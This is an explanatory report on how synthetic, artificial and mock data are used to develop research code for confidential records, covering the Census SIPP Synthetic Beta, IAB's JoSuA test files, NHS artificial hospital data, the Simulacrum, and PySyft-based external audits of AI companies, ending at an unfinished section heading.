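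Jordan Stanley and Evan Totty, who used to help with validation runs at the Bureau, computed more than 500 statistics involving earnings on both files. Some are simple descriptions, such as average pay by sex, race and education. Others are regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with another while holding others fixed, and several of these repeat the main analyses of published papers. For each statistic, Stanley and Totty calculated the difference between the synthetic and confidential results as a percentage of the confidential result.

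The median difference was 8% for descriptive statistics and 24% for regressions. Excluding a single study of disability insurance lowers the median for regressions to 12%.

Median earnings were almost the same in both files. Means were slightly higher in the synthetic file, and measures of how much earnings vary were often much higher. On average, the standard deviation of a person's earnings over the years was about twice as large. Stanley and Totty expected such a pattern because a privacy method has to alter extreme values, and a few extreme values can move the mean without moving the median.

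The shares of missing earnings in the confidential and synthetic samples matched to within half a percentage point. The share of people with any earnings in a given month was also close, typically within about one point. But over a full year, 68% of people in the confidential sample reported some earnings to the survey, against 75% in the synthetic one. A person has no earnings for the year only if all twelve months are zero. If the models occasionally generate a month's pay for someone who was out of work all year, too many people will have earnings for the year, but a check of the monthly columns alone would miss the error because each month still looks about right.

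Stanley and Totty also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from each of 94 regression coefficients. A coefficient is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a value that far from zero.

| Result on the synthetic file | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as on the confidential file | 59 |
| A significant effect is no longer significant | 31 |
| A significant effect appears that is not in the confidential file | 2 |
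| A significant effect has the opposite direction | 2 |

The synthetic and confidential data led to the same conclusion in 63% of cases. When the conclusions differed, the synthetic data nearly always failed to show a real effect. The direction of the effect matched in 79% of cases, whether or not the effect was significant.

Confidence intervals did worse. The synthetic intervals were on average almost twice as wide as the confidential ones, yet only 35% of them contained the confidential estimate, and 48% did not overlap with the confidential interval. The combining rule is designed to measure only the noise from sampling and from the random draws. If all four copies share the same mistake, their estimates will be similar and *B* will be small. Adding more copies would make the economist more confident in the wrong number without correcting the mistake.

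These percentages depend on which analyses Stanley and Totty chose. More studies of minimum wages would have lowered the score, and more studies of pay and education would have raised it. Stanley and Totty also treat the confidential file as the truth, although people misreport their earnings to surveys. They expect future synthetic data to do at least as well, because the Bureau chose its method in 2003 and newer methods can be more accurate. That may well be right, but they did not test any such data.

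### Where the results diverge

The synthetic file reproduced the most familiar findings about pay. In both files the gap between men and women narrowed over the decades, the premium for a college degree rose, and earnings climbed until middle age and then fell. The sizes of pay differences were less reliable in the synthetic file. People with an advanced degree earned 328% more than people who had not finished high school in the confidential file, and 453% more in the synthetic one.

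| Analysis | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in pay from a year of schooling, simple regression | 11–13% | 13–16% |
| The same gain, estimated from quarter of birth | 22% | 11–13%, not significant |
| Later earnings of men eligible for the Vietnam draft | 11.4% lower | 11.7% lower |
| Effect of a higher minimum wage on teenagers' wages | Wages rise | No effect found |
| Couples in which the wife earns just over half the income | Sudden drop in number | No sudden drop |

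The minimum-wage study failed because the Bureau's models did not include the minimum wage. Stanley and Totty added it from public tables after the data were synthesized, matching it to each person's state and year.

Suppose the minimum wage is $7 in one state and $10 in another, and teenagers earn an average of $9 in the first and $11 in the second. A model that predicts teenagers' wages from age alone will generate wages around $10 in both states, so the $2 difference disappears. An economist who adds the minimum wage to this synthetic file and regresses wages on it will find an effect close to zero, however many teenagers the file contains.

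In general, suppose real earnings *Y* depend on *X* and *Z*, but the synthesis model draws *Y* from *X* alone. Among synthetic people with the same *X*, earnings are then unrelated to *Z*, so a regression of *Y* on both variables will give *Z* a coefficient near zero. The synthetic data can reproduce a relationship between *Y* and *Z* only to the extent that *X* accounts for it. In the invented example, a model that also used the state as a predictor would have kept the gap between the two averages, even without information about minimum wages.

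A model can also leave out a relationship between two variables that are both in the file. Economists worry that a simple comparison of pay and schooling partly measures ability, because able people may stay in school longer and would earn more anyway. Researchers can try to avoid this problem by using quarter of birth. Americans born early in the year historically started school at an older age, so they could legally drop out after less schooling. Quarter of birth should have little else to do with pay, so researchers can estimate the effect of schooling by dividing the difference in pay between people born at different times of year by the difference in their schooling.

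That calculation needs a link between birth date and schooling, and the Bureau's model for education did not include the administrative date of birth. Schooling in the synthetic file therefore barely differs by quarter of birth, and the economist divides by a number close to zero. She still gets an estimate of 11 to 13%, which looks reasonable. To see that it is worthless, she has to look at the first step, where quarter of birth no longer predicts schooling.

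But the same date of birth worked well in the study of the Vietnam draft. The lottery gave each birthday a random number, and men with low numbers could be drafted. The synthetic file reproduced their later loss of earnings almost exactly, even though the lottery affected fewer than ten years of births. An economist could not have predicted from the list of variables that one study based on birthdays would succeed and the other would fail. Stanley and Totty suggest that agencies publish more about their synthesis models so that users can judge this in advance. The Bureau may be reluctant to publish much more, given how much it withholds for fear of reconstruction.

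Studies that follow the same person over time also gave poor results in the synthetic file. In one published analysis, a simple regression estimated the earnings gain from a year of schooling at 9.2% in the confidential file and 7.0% in the synthetic one. A regression that compared each person only with themselves in other years gave 7.7% and 4.2%. More elaborate versions found gains of 2 to 8% in the confidential file, but only one of ten estimates stayed positive and significant in the synthetic file. Stanley and Totty think the likely cause is that the Bureau modelled the level of earnings in each year instead of the change from one year to the next. In the study of disability insurance, which also followed people over time, people in the confidential file were much less likely to have any earnings after they became disabled and received benefits. The synthetic file also showed a drop,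 but in one version of the analysis it was less than a tenth of the size.

Smooth models also blur sudden changes. The economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan studied how often wives earn more than their husbands. In the confidential file, the number of couples falls abruptly where the wife's share of their income passes one half. The economists found no such drop in the synthetic file, but a validation run they requested showed it clearly, and they published the validated result in 2015.

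### Code that runs and conclusions that hold

Bertrand and her colleagues' code ran on both the synthetic and confidential files, but it gave the right answer only on the confidential one. Researchers can therefore infer very little about the conclusion from a successful trial run, even on synthetic data this elaborate.

Synthetic data catch more mistakes than random dummy data, such as reversed codes for education, but only where the synthesis preserved the relationship involved. If an economist using synthetic data finds no effect of the minimum wage, the cause could be a bug in the code, a relationship the synthesis model missed, or a policy that has no effect.

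She can rule out some bugs by adding a known effect to the synthetic data, as the epidemiologist could with her invented patients on OpenSAFELY. If she raises the synthetic wages by 10% wherever the minimum wage is high, her regression should estimate an increase of roughly 10%.

The greater danger is that a researcher sees no effect in the synthetic data and abandons the project. Bertrand and her colleagues had reason to distrust the synthetic result because they had seen the break in other datasets, but someone testing a new idea has no such reason. In 31 of the 35 cases where Stanley and Totty's conclusions differed between the two files, an effect in the confidential data was missing from the synthetic file. A researcher who no longer believes in an effect won't request a validation run for it. Researchers should therefore decide what to validate by how well the question suits the synthesis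 model, rather than by whether the synthetic result looks interesting.

Stanley and Totty point out that the limit on validated output could make it hard for an economist to keep adjusting her analysis until the result is significant, which is the usual advantage of working blind.

### Automating the validation run

For each validation run, Census employees read the code, run it and check the output by hand. They can do this for a few hundred users but not for many thousands. The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, has been working with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on a server that automates most of this work for tax data.

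*Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a researcher writes her program using a synthetic version of the tax records, then uploads the program to a server. The server runs it and adds random noise to the results, so an employee doesn't need to check each number. She views the noisy results inside the secure environment and can refine them, which uses part of a privacy budget that limits how much she may learn in total. When she is satisfied, she uses a second budget to release the results she wants to publish, and downloads them.

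The team built a first version in 2020 and 2021. *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype* (Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who tried it asked for more kinds of analysis (especially regressions), a familiar programming language such as R or Stata, and finer control over their budgets. The second version, finished in early 2024, accepts R programs, supports many regressions and shows users how much noise to expect before they use any of their budget. It did not yet hold confidential tax records, and used public data instead so that people could test it safely. The tests could therefore show whether researchers find the server usable, but not how it handles the errors and oddities of real tax returns.

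Both accounts list error messages as an unsolved problem. A program's author needs to know why it crashed, but the error message may include the value that caused the crash. For example, an R program that expects a number and finds "3,250,000 (amended)" might print that text, and the researcher would learn what somebody reported to the IRS.

Hiding the text of the message does not fully solve this, because the crash itself reveals information. Suppose a researcher's program is written to stop if a certain dentist in a small town earned more than $500,000. Even if the server reports only "failed" or "completed", the researcher learns whether the dentist earned more than that. She can then try $250,000 or $750,000, depending on the result. Twenty such runs would be enough to find any income below about $1 million to the nearest dollar, without the server ever releasing a statistic.

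Systems that involve people avoid some of this. At the Census Bureau, an employee sees the error and returns the program for correction. OpenSAFELY keeps its error logs inside the secure environment. An automated server could show only the line number and general type of error, and count each failed run against the researcher's budget. An honest researcher would then use up some of her budget on typing mistakes and have less information to fix them.

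She would make fewer such mistakes if the synthetic data shared more of the real data's defects. If her test file had contained an entry like "3,250,000 (amended)", the program would have crashed on her own computer, where she could read the whole message. To expose these mistakes, the synthetic file needs the right formats, missing values and odd entries much more than accurate relationships between variables. Vilhuber argues more generally that if validation were fast enough, agencies could release lower-quality synthetic data and researchers would still accept them.

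## Test files and artificial data in research data centres

Research data centres (usually called "trusted research environments" in Britain) let approved outsiders analyse an agency's confidential records under supervision. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, has one in Nuremberg that works much as Vilhuber suggests. It gives researchers a crude test file and runs their finished code on the real records within minutes or hours. The centre opened in 2004 and has about 1,400 users and 21 staff, according to vom Berge (2025), in *Das Forschungsdatenzentrum (FDZ) der Bundesagentur für Arbeit (BA)*.

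IAB's most detailed datasets show the exact days on which people worked, looked for work or received benefits, in some cases since 1975. They contain no names or addresses, but IAB still keeps them on an isolated network.

### The secure room and the remote job

A researcher can travel to one of the centre's secure rooms and work directly on the records at a computer without internet access. If her script crashes, she can look at the row that caused it. She can't take her results home until staff have checked them.

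A researcher can also write her script on test data at her own desk and send it to IAB as a remote job, without ever seeing the records. Some projects now have a remote desktop as well, which lets researchers see the data from their own workplace. According to *Basics*, a chapter of IAB's user manual, these researchers may not need to set up the test data.

Until 2015, researchers emailed their scripts and IAB's staff copied each one to the isolated network by hand. The staff handled about 1,800 jobs this way in 2014. JoSuA, a web system described in *A Modern Job Submission Application* (Eberle, Müller and Heining, 2016), replaced this procedure. A year after its launch, researchers were submitting about 700 jobs a month.

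JoSuA has two modes. In Internal Use mode, which is for developing a script, software censors the output automatically and displays it as an image that the researcher may not copy. The system also blocks Stata's `list` command, which prints individual records. In Presentation/Publication mode, a member of staff reads the output before the researcher can download it. The review took an average of 16 minutes per job in 2015, and up to three hours. About 85% of jobs use Internal Use mode, so staff don't have to read the output of most jobs.

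A project may submit nine internal jobs a day and eight publication jobs a month, according to IAB's *How to use JoSuA*. Internal results usually appear within minutes, but can take several hours when the system is busy. IAB's staff don't correct scripts. A job that stops because of a programming error still counts towards the limit, according to IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*.

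IAB's users can see real estimates up to nine times a day, so they get little of the protection against bias that working blind can offer. *To democratize research with sensitive data* (2024) describes a stricter arrangement, in which researchers run their scripts on the real data only once.

### What IAB's test file keeps

IAB's best-documented test file imitates the Sample of Integrated Labour Market Biographies, a large collection of individual work histories. The edition with data up to 2014 contains 161,271 records of 19,543 fictitious people. IAB made it by taking a 1.1% sample of the real dataset and replacing the values with others drawn at random from the same column, so each column keeps nearly the same distribution.

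IAB replaced some columns together so that their values remained consistent. For example, a district stays in the right federal state, and an employer's full-time staff don't outnumber its total staff. IAB shifted most dates within the same year but kept the order of events and the overlaps between them. These overlaps are the hardest part of the dataset to handle in code, because someone can hold a job, receive benefits and be registered as a jobseeker at the same time. A researcher can use the test file to check that her script handles such cases.

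IAB states in its manual that test data "cannot be used for analysis". It replaced wages separately from gender, age and training, and assigned people to employers at random, so a researcher can't use the data to learn who earns what. A script that estimates the wage gain from vocational training will run, but it should find a gain of about zero. Employers can also appear to change industry when a new industry classification takes effect.

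The test file also leaves out people with 20 or more records and people who have only employment records. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people first claimed benefits or registered as jobseekers after 2010. Her script finds the year each person first did so, then counts the years greater than 2010. Everyone in the test file has such a year, so the script works. In the real data, people with only employment records have a missing value instead. Stata, the only program that JoSuA runs, treats a missing value as larger than any number, so the script counts all these people as having first claimed or registered after 2010.

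If 100 out of 1,000 people first claimed after 2010 and 500 never claimed, she will report 60% instead of 10%. She would probably notice an error that large, but not if only a few people in her sample had never claimed. IAB's documentation mentions the missing groups, so she can test for this bug by deleting the benefit and jobseeker records of a few fictitious people.

Other errors come from differences between a researcher's computer and IAB's. IAB asks researchers to copy its folder structure at home, keep the file paths in a separate file and upload their scripts unchanged. Stata may still load an add-on package that a researcher has installed on her own computer but not at IAB, so she should restrict the folders it searches. The test file contains every sensitive column, but the real file will contain only those she requested, so she also has to delete the others. The real files are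 also much larger, and a script that takes a minute at home may take far longer at IAB or run out of memory.

### NHS England's artificial hospital records

IAB's test file began as real work histories. NHS England builds artificial hospital records from nothing but counts. They imitate Hospital Episode Statistics, which cover admissions, outpatient appointments and emergency visits at NHS hospitals in England. NHS Digital's *Artificial data pilot* offers three such datasets, each as a sample of 10,000 rows or a full version of a million. (NHS Digital has since merged into NHS England.) The process has four steps:

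1. A program counts how often each value occurs in each column, taking every column separately. It removes patient numbers and suppresses small counts.
2. Reviewers check the counts under the same rules as for published statistics.
3. A second program, which has no access to the real records, draws a value for each column at random and combines the values into a record.
4. The program tidies the records, for example by swapping birth and death dates that are in the wrong order, and adds invented patient numbers.

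These invented records show what happens to three columns:

| Source | Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5 | male | croup |
| Real | 31 | female | childbirth |
| Real | 83 | female | dementia |
| Artificial | 83 | female | childbirth |
| Artificial | 5 | female | dementia |
| Artificial | 31 | male | croup |

Every column contains the same values in both halves of the table, but the artificial records include an 83-year-old giving birth and a child with dementia. NHS Digital gives the example of a five-year-old who visits the geriatrics department.

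Suppose that half of 10,000 real patients are female, 40% are aged 15 to 49, and 10% are in hospital for childbirth. All 1,000 births are to women in that age group. When the program draws each column independently, the share of records with a given combination is the product of the separate shares:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

The artificial file will therefore contain the correct total of about 1,000 births, but only about 200 of them will be to women aged 15 to 49. A researcher who checks the columns one at a time will find nothing wrong.

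The file is still useful for checking diagnosis codes. If she mistypes the code for a common disease, she will find no patients and know that something is wrong. OpenSAFELY's generator would hide this mistake because it copies codes from the query. For a rare disease, she may find no patients even with the correct code, since NHS England suppresses small counts. NHS Digital's *Artificial HES user notice* warns that the file is unsuitable for testing changes to the real dataset or checking its quality.

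University College London Hospitals (UCLH) has published a file with similar faults for a project on air pollution and premature birth. In *Synthetic Electronic Health Record data generated at UCLH*, South and Piatek (2025) say they generated its columns independently, so a patient may be born after dying. A script that correctly removes impossible dates could discard much of such a file. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* suggests fixing medical dates by generating a date of diagnosis and a length of survival, then calculating the date of death from them.

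### The Simulacrum, a closer copy

Researchers in England can use a much closer copy of cancer records, called the Simulacrum. It is a public synthetic version of the Cancer Analysis System, which covers more than 98% of people diagnosed and treated for cancer in England. Its makers fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model, to the real records, so the file keeps some of the relationships between variables, as the SIPP Synthetic Beta does.

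The Simulacrum, an artificial cancer dataset, does not preserve every pattern in the real data. NHS Digital's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used* reports that it has more men with ovarian cancer than the real data. *Background on the Simulacrum*, from its developer, Health Data Insight, warns that results become more approximate as queries become more complex. For example, a count of lung cancer patients should be close to the real one, but a count of women over 70 with lung cancer at a particular stage may not be.

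Researchers can't run code on the real registry themselves. They write it on the Simulacrum and hand it to analysts who have access.

### Do such files save time?

*Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research* (Kafatos, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. It reviews 18 cancer projects that one research group at the drug company Amgen carried out between 2021 and 2024. Programmers, mostly at the data company IQVIA, developed the code on the Simulacrum. Analysts at Health Data Insight then ran it on the real registry, in sessions that took about five hours per project.

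Twelve projects needed only one session and one release of results. Five needed two, and one needed three. Some repeats were due to bugs, but others happened because researchers wanted to change a definition or redraw a graph after seeing results.

The thirteen projects with a known start date for the coding took 2.3 months on average from that date to the final release. The project-by-project figures give an average of about 1.4 months for projects with a single release and 3.4 months for those with more. Repeated runs probably explain part of the gap, but complicated projects are also likely to take longer and need more runs.

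The twelve single-session projects don't show that the code ran correctly the first time, because the programmers and analysts could fix problems during the session. Kafatos and colleagues also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how long the same projects would have taken without the Simulacrum. They acknowledge this and add that project times did not improve over the years, even though the team gained experience. Most of them work for the organizations that run the arrangement, which gives them an interest in its success.

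No published study appears to compare similar projects with and without stand-in data. ADR UK, which funds research access to British administrative data, claims in *Why we’re exploring the potential of synthetic data to support public-good research* that people who write code while waiting for approval can finish significantly sooner. This is plausible, but it gives no measurement. *Development and implementation of a distributed data network* describes a synthetic file that spared American health departments from helping to debug HIV researchers' programs, but does not report how many hours it saved.

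Other British work has collected opinions. UK Data Service's *The Role of Synthetic Data in Research* (2025) draws on surveys, case studies and a focus group of six people from secure research environments. It found that unclear law, limited resources and inconsistent quality checks were holding synthetic data back. For *What are the useful characteristics of synthetic data?* (2026), Pattinson and Oliver interviewed 19 researchers about the features they wanted. Neither study measured how long a project took. According to ADR UK's *Exploring the potential of synthetic data*, a workshop in May 2025 concluded that the field needs more examples to test the value of synthetic data.

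IAB has before-and-after figures for JoSuA. Staff spent about 120 hours checking output in the first quarter of 2015 and about 90 hours a year later, although researchers were submitting several times as many jobs. That saving came from Internal Use mode, so it does not measure the effect of test files. IAB could probably measure that effect from its own job logs by comparing how often jobs fail with and without a test file, since it provides them for most of its datasets but not for the extra modules.

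The time saved must also depend on how long it takes to repeat a failed run. At IAB, a researcher who finds a typing mistake can usually try again the same day. In the Simulacrum projects, another run meant arranging a new session with the analysts and then waiting an average of two weeks for the results, so a good test file saves more time there.

### Why custodians prefer the rougher file

Custodians mostly recommend crude files because they are easier to release safely. UCLH can always release a file made without patient data, such as one with ages rolled on a 101-sided die. If someone weights the die towards the patients' real average age, the hospital must first check the file for disclosure. Harris and Lai (2024), in *Example (synthetic) electronic health record data*, avoided the problem by writing their own rules, such as equal numbers of men and women, and by taking ethnicity from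 the census.

Even a single real column can identify someone. UCLH gives the example of a file of Covid patients that includes the number of rooms in each home. Only one London home has 775 rooms, so a row with that number would reveal Queen Elizabeth's medical history. The remedies in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* include rounding numbers, merging rare categories and removing artificial records that match a unique real person. Custodians have far more to check if they also preserve combinations of columns.

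*It does what it says on the tin* (Raab, 2026) reports that data owners in a recent British consultation preferred files that preserve only the properties of individual columns. Research Data Scotland's *Synthetic data policy* notes that researchers might have to enter a secure environment to use a high-fidelity file. They would then face much of the delay the file was meant to avoid.

Researchers are also more tempted to publish results from artificial data when it closely resembles the real data. Five-year-olds in geriatric wards are obviously artificial, but a survival curve from the Simulacrum could look entirely believable. NHS Digital therefore says nobody should use the Simulacrum to answer epidemiological questions or make clinical decisions. *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* recommends putting "synthetic" in the file name and "synth_" before every column name. A script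 that uses those column names will fail on the real data unless the researcher removes the prefix.

Raab points out that files that preserve single columns, but not the relationships between them, are of limited use for planning a study or teaching. She proposes a compromise in which the custodian chooses certain tables, such as diagnosis by age and diagnosis by sex, and makes them safe to release. A program then generates records that approximately match these tables. Users know which relationships to trust, whereas users of the SIPP Synthetic Beta often had to guess.

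Raab rounds every count up to a multiple of ten to make the tables safe. Suppose one table shows 127 people with a disease and another shows that 126 of them are under 90. Anyone who subtracts the numbers learns that one patient is 90 or older. After rounding, both tables show 130, so subtracting no longer reveals that patient.

The program uses iterative proportional fitting. It starts with equal counts for every possible combination of values, scales them to match the first table, then the next, and repeats this until they roughly match all the tables. In the childbirth example, nearly all births would go to women of the right age. The rounding rule also turns zeros into tens, which would produce ten men giving birth, so the custodian has to mark impossible combinations and keep them at zero.

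Raab tried the method on 51,064 heads of household from Edinburgh's 1901 census. The table of combinations for only eleven columns had more than 50 million cells, and her laptop could not have handled a larger one. Each extra yes-or-no column doubles the size of the table, so a custodian of hospital records with dozens of columns would need to choose a few or use different software.

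## PySyft: mock data in outside audits of AI companies

When outsiders audit an AI company, the custodian of the data is the company itself. It has trade secrets to protect as well as its users' privacy, and it may not like what the auditors find. OpenMined, a nonprofit founded in 2017, develops PySyft, a free Python library that lets outsiders run code on a company's data or model without receiving a copy. The auditors write their code using mock data, PySyft's name for the public fake version of a private dataset.

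Most of what we know about PySyft comes from OpenMined and its partners. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives an outside account of two deployments, but it isn't fully independent. Beers and Toner wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to run AI evaluations with PySyft in collaboration with OpenMined, which may provide more independent evidence.

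### From the mock to a released result

OpenMined's *Part 3*, a chapter of the PySyft tutorial, follows a data scientist called Rachel who wants to study a research centre's breast cancer records. Owen, who manages the data, has set up a server called a Datasite to hold the private records. His dataset has two assets, a table of measurements and a table of the labels to predict, each with a private part and a mock part.

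1. Rachel logs in and looks at the first rows of the mock tables. She has no permission to open the private ones.
2. She sees that the mock has one row per sample and one column per measurement, and assumes that the real table has the same layout.
3. She writes a Python function that sets aside a quarter of the samples, rescales the measurements, fits a simple classifier to the rest and returns two accuracy scores.
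4. She runs the function on the mock tables.
5. She wraps the function in a PySyft command that ties it to the two assets, adds a description of her study and submits both. If she tries to run the function on the private data before Owen approves it, she gets an error.
6. Owen reads the code, approves it and has it run on the private tables.
7. He checks the result against the dataset's privacy policy and releases it to her.

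Rachel writes in her description that she will process the labels with a tool called LabelEncoder, but her function never uses it. The slip is harmless, but Owen would miss it if he read only the description. According to OpenMined's product page, *PySyft*, employees in the most secure setting see every line of research code that runs on private data. Companies can also let the software approve some requests automatically.

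Owen reviews the code to protect the records, and he may not notice that an analysis is unsound. Suppose one column records whether the patient later had a tumour removed. On random mock values, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the classifier scores about 50% with or without that column. On the real records, the classifier might score 98% with that column, because surgeons operate on people who already have a diagnosis. Rachel could then believe that her measurements predict cancer.

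### How exact the "exact replica" is

OpenMined's *PySyft FAQs* says that researchers write their code on "an exact replica of the real data". OpenMined explains later on the page that the mock data has the same or similar column types and number of rows, but randomly generated values. The product page also says that the values are random.

The "replica" therefore copies only the structure of the data. Such a mock belongs at the lowest level of the ONS fidelity scale, whose highest level is called *replica*. OpenMined uses the phrase to explain why a data owner can run the researcher's code unaltered, and a matching structure is often enough for that. But the phrase appears in an answer to how researchers can be sure their results are accurate, and they can't tell that from a mock with random values.

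OpenMined also encourages owners to reproduce the real data's defects in the mock. This is good advice, and it would raise the mock to roughly the level that ONS calls *valid*. But OpenMined's reason for saying that mocks don't leak private data is that their values are purely random, which would no longer be true. An owner who copies in a real malformed entry, such as a phone number in the age column, would publish someone's phone number, so she should invent a similar entry instead.

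The FAQ claims more broadly that researchers can do anything with PySyft that they could do with their own copy of the data, and at worst have to wait for approval. This is true only as long as the data owner keeps approving their requests. Researchers who suspect dirty data can request summary statistics or ask to see a few odd records.

### Suggestive videos at Dailymotion

The first platforms to try PySyft did so through the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online services that formed after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and streamed the killings on Facebook. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist content. An entry called *OpenMined* in the UK government's collection of AI assurance techniques reports that by November 2023 four outside researchers had sent queries to Dailymotion, a French video platform, and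 LinkedIn. The first researcher gathered descriptive statistics from both companies so that the others could plan their studies around real figures, which random mock data could not supply.

Dailymotion's dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. According to Beers and Toner, the company gave the researchers mock data to develop their code on. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos by comparing each video's suggestiveness score with its amplification. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and the code, and allowed the code to run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

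A finding of no effect is hard to check on random mock data, because a broken script would also find no effect. Take four invented videos, and suppose the script accidentally reorders the column of recommendations without reordering the scores:

| Video | Suggestiveness | Recommendations | Recommendations after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 200 | 400 |
| B | 0.4 | 400 | 800 |
| C | 0.6 | 600 | 200 |
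| D | 0.8 | 800 | 600 |

In the correct data, recommendations rise by 100 for every 0.1 on the suggestiveness scale. After the mistake, a regression gives a slope of exactly zero. On random mock data, the correct script and the faulty one would both find a slope near zero. The researchers could have distinguished the two scripts by making suggestive mock videos more popular and checking whether each script detected the relationship. Beers and Toner mention no such test.

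They don't give the size of the estimated effect or its margin of error either. The results were also protected by differential privacy, which usually adds random noise so that nobody can tell from a result whether a particular person is in the data. That noise could hide a small effect. If the script was sound, the study is evidence against strong amplification of suggestive videos, but weaker evidence against a slight preference for them.

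The entry in the government's collection, written from OpenMined's point of view, concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. It also warns that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The Dailymotion study supports the narrower claim that a willing company can let outsiders analyse a table without giving it to them. Beers and Toner point out that in the deployments so far, companies could refuse any question, and they suggest laws requiring companies to answer important ones.

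### Searching private training data

OpenMined's next demonstration used text instead of a table. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, hosted a private set of more than 200,000 documents for training a language model. An outside evaluator searched it for information about three biological agents, fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* explains that the aim was to find out whether somebody could do this without being able to read the documents.

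The documents came from two existing collections, Falcon-RefinedWeb and OpenOrca, and from a non-public set that the UK AI Safety Institute supplied because it contained a lot about the three agents. The mock data had the same schema and structure as the real documents, without the private content. The evaluator, whom the published accounts do not name, used the mock data to learn how the documents were organized and what a query could contain, then wrote a keyword search and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code and ran it on the real documents.

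The search used a method called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words. In its simplest form, a document's score for a word is

*score = f × log(N/n)*

Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *n* is how many of them contain the word. Every English document contains "the", so *N/n* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the word has a weight of 0.

The score depends on the whole collection, so a cut-off that works on a mock can fail on the real documents. Suppose a mock has 1,000 documents, 500 of which contain "influenza". Each mention then scores log 2, or about 0.7. If the evaluator wants only documents with at least two mentions, she can set the cut-off at 1. But if 100 of 200,000 real documents contain the word, each mention scores log 2,000, or about 7.6. The search then returns every document that mentions influenza even once, without producing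 an error.

The actual search gave these results. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Returned per 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 3 |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 3 |
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 1 |

For RSV, these figures work out to about 60 documents returned, about seven of them relevant, and about four relevant documents missed. EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" did better because people write it in fewer ways. It doesn't explain the many false matches for RSV, but on the web RSV also stands for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible.

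EleutherAI stresses that the search was only meant to establish whether the agents appear in the data at all. A search with a recall of 60% can often do that. If it has a 60% chance of finding each relevant document, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of five documents is about 1% (0.4⁵). However, the chances were probably not independent. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents, so the search might have missed an agent that the training set covered only in supplier catalogues.

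The evaluator received a summary of the results but none of the documents. Reading a few documents the search had missed would have shown her how to improve it, and EleutherAI acknowledges that a developer might release samples for this reason. A researcher with her own copy could have read them, so using PySyft limits what researchers can inspect as well as taking more time.

EleutherAI could calculate precision and recall only because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody would know this, so if a search returned nothing, nobody could tell whether the data were clean or the search was poor. EleutherAI concludes that evaluators must measure how well their method works before they send it. They cannot do this on a mock without realistic text, but they can use public text. The evaluator could have mixed articles about influenza into ordinary web pages, run her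 search on the mixture and counted how many of the articles it found.

### GPT-2 in a secure enclave

An outside evaluator also has to trust that the company ran her code on the right data. A health service has little reason to swap its records, but an AI company might prefer auditors to see a cleaner dataset or a safer model. In *PySyft FAQs*, OpenMined says its identifiers guard against accidental swaps. It recommends zero-knowledge proofs to guard against deliberate ones, but calls this use experimental. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the data.

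The evaluator may also have information to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that most proposals protect the company's privacy but neglect the evaluator's. If the company sees the evaluator's test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and a high score on them would then mean little.

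A secure enclave can help with both problems. It is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the cloud provider that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. In a check called attestation, each party compares this fingerprint with the expected one before sending anything secret.

In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In the enclave, GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that each party also supplied a mock of its stand-in, "entirely fabricated" but with the same interface, for developing the evaluation code.

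The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the model and data, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation. Beers and Toner say only that the run took under two hours. Neither figure shows how long an audit of a large model would take.

The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a piece of code and run it together in an enclave. Because it used GPT-2, which anyone can download, it could not show that Anthropic would trust an enclave with weights it wanted to keep secret. It also did not test whether evaluators can write working code for a model whose design they don't know, since they could see GPT-2's full architecture. The code only fed questions to the model and collected its answers, so the pilot did not test work on activations. OpenMined wrote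 in 2026 that the pilot missed the central milestone of protecting real confidential assets on both sides.

Beers and Toner were more optimistic and wrote that the foundational research problems of scaling up had already been solved. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues listed several that remained, including the risk that the timing of messages between many chips might reveal secrets about a large model.

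### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, seen through its answers

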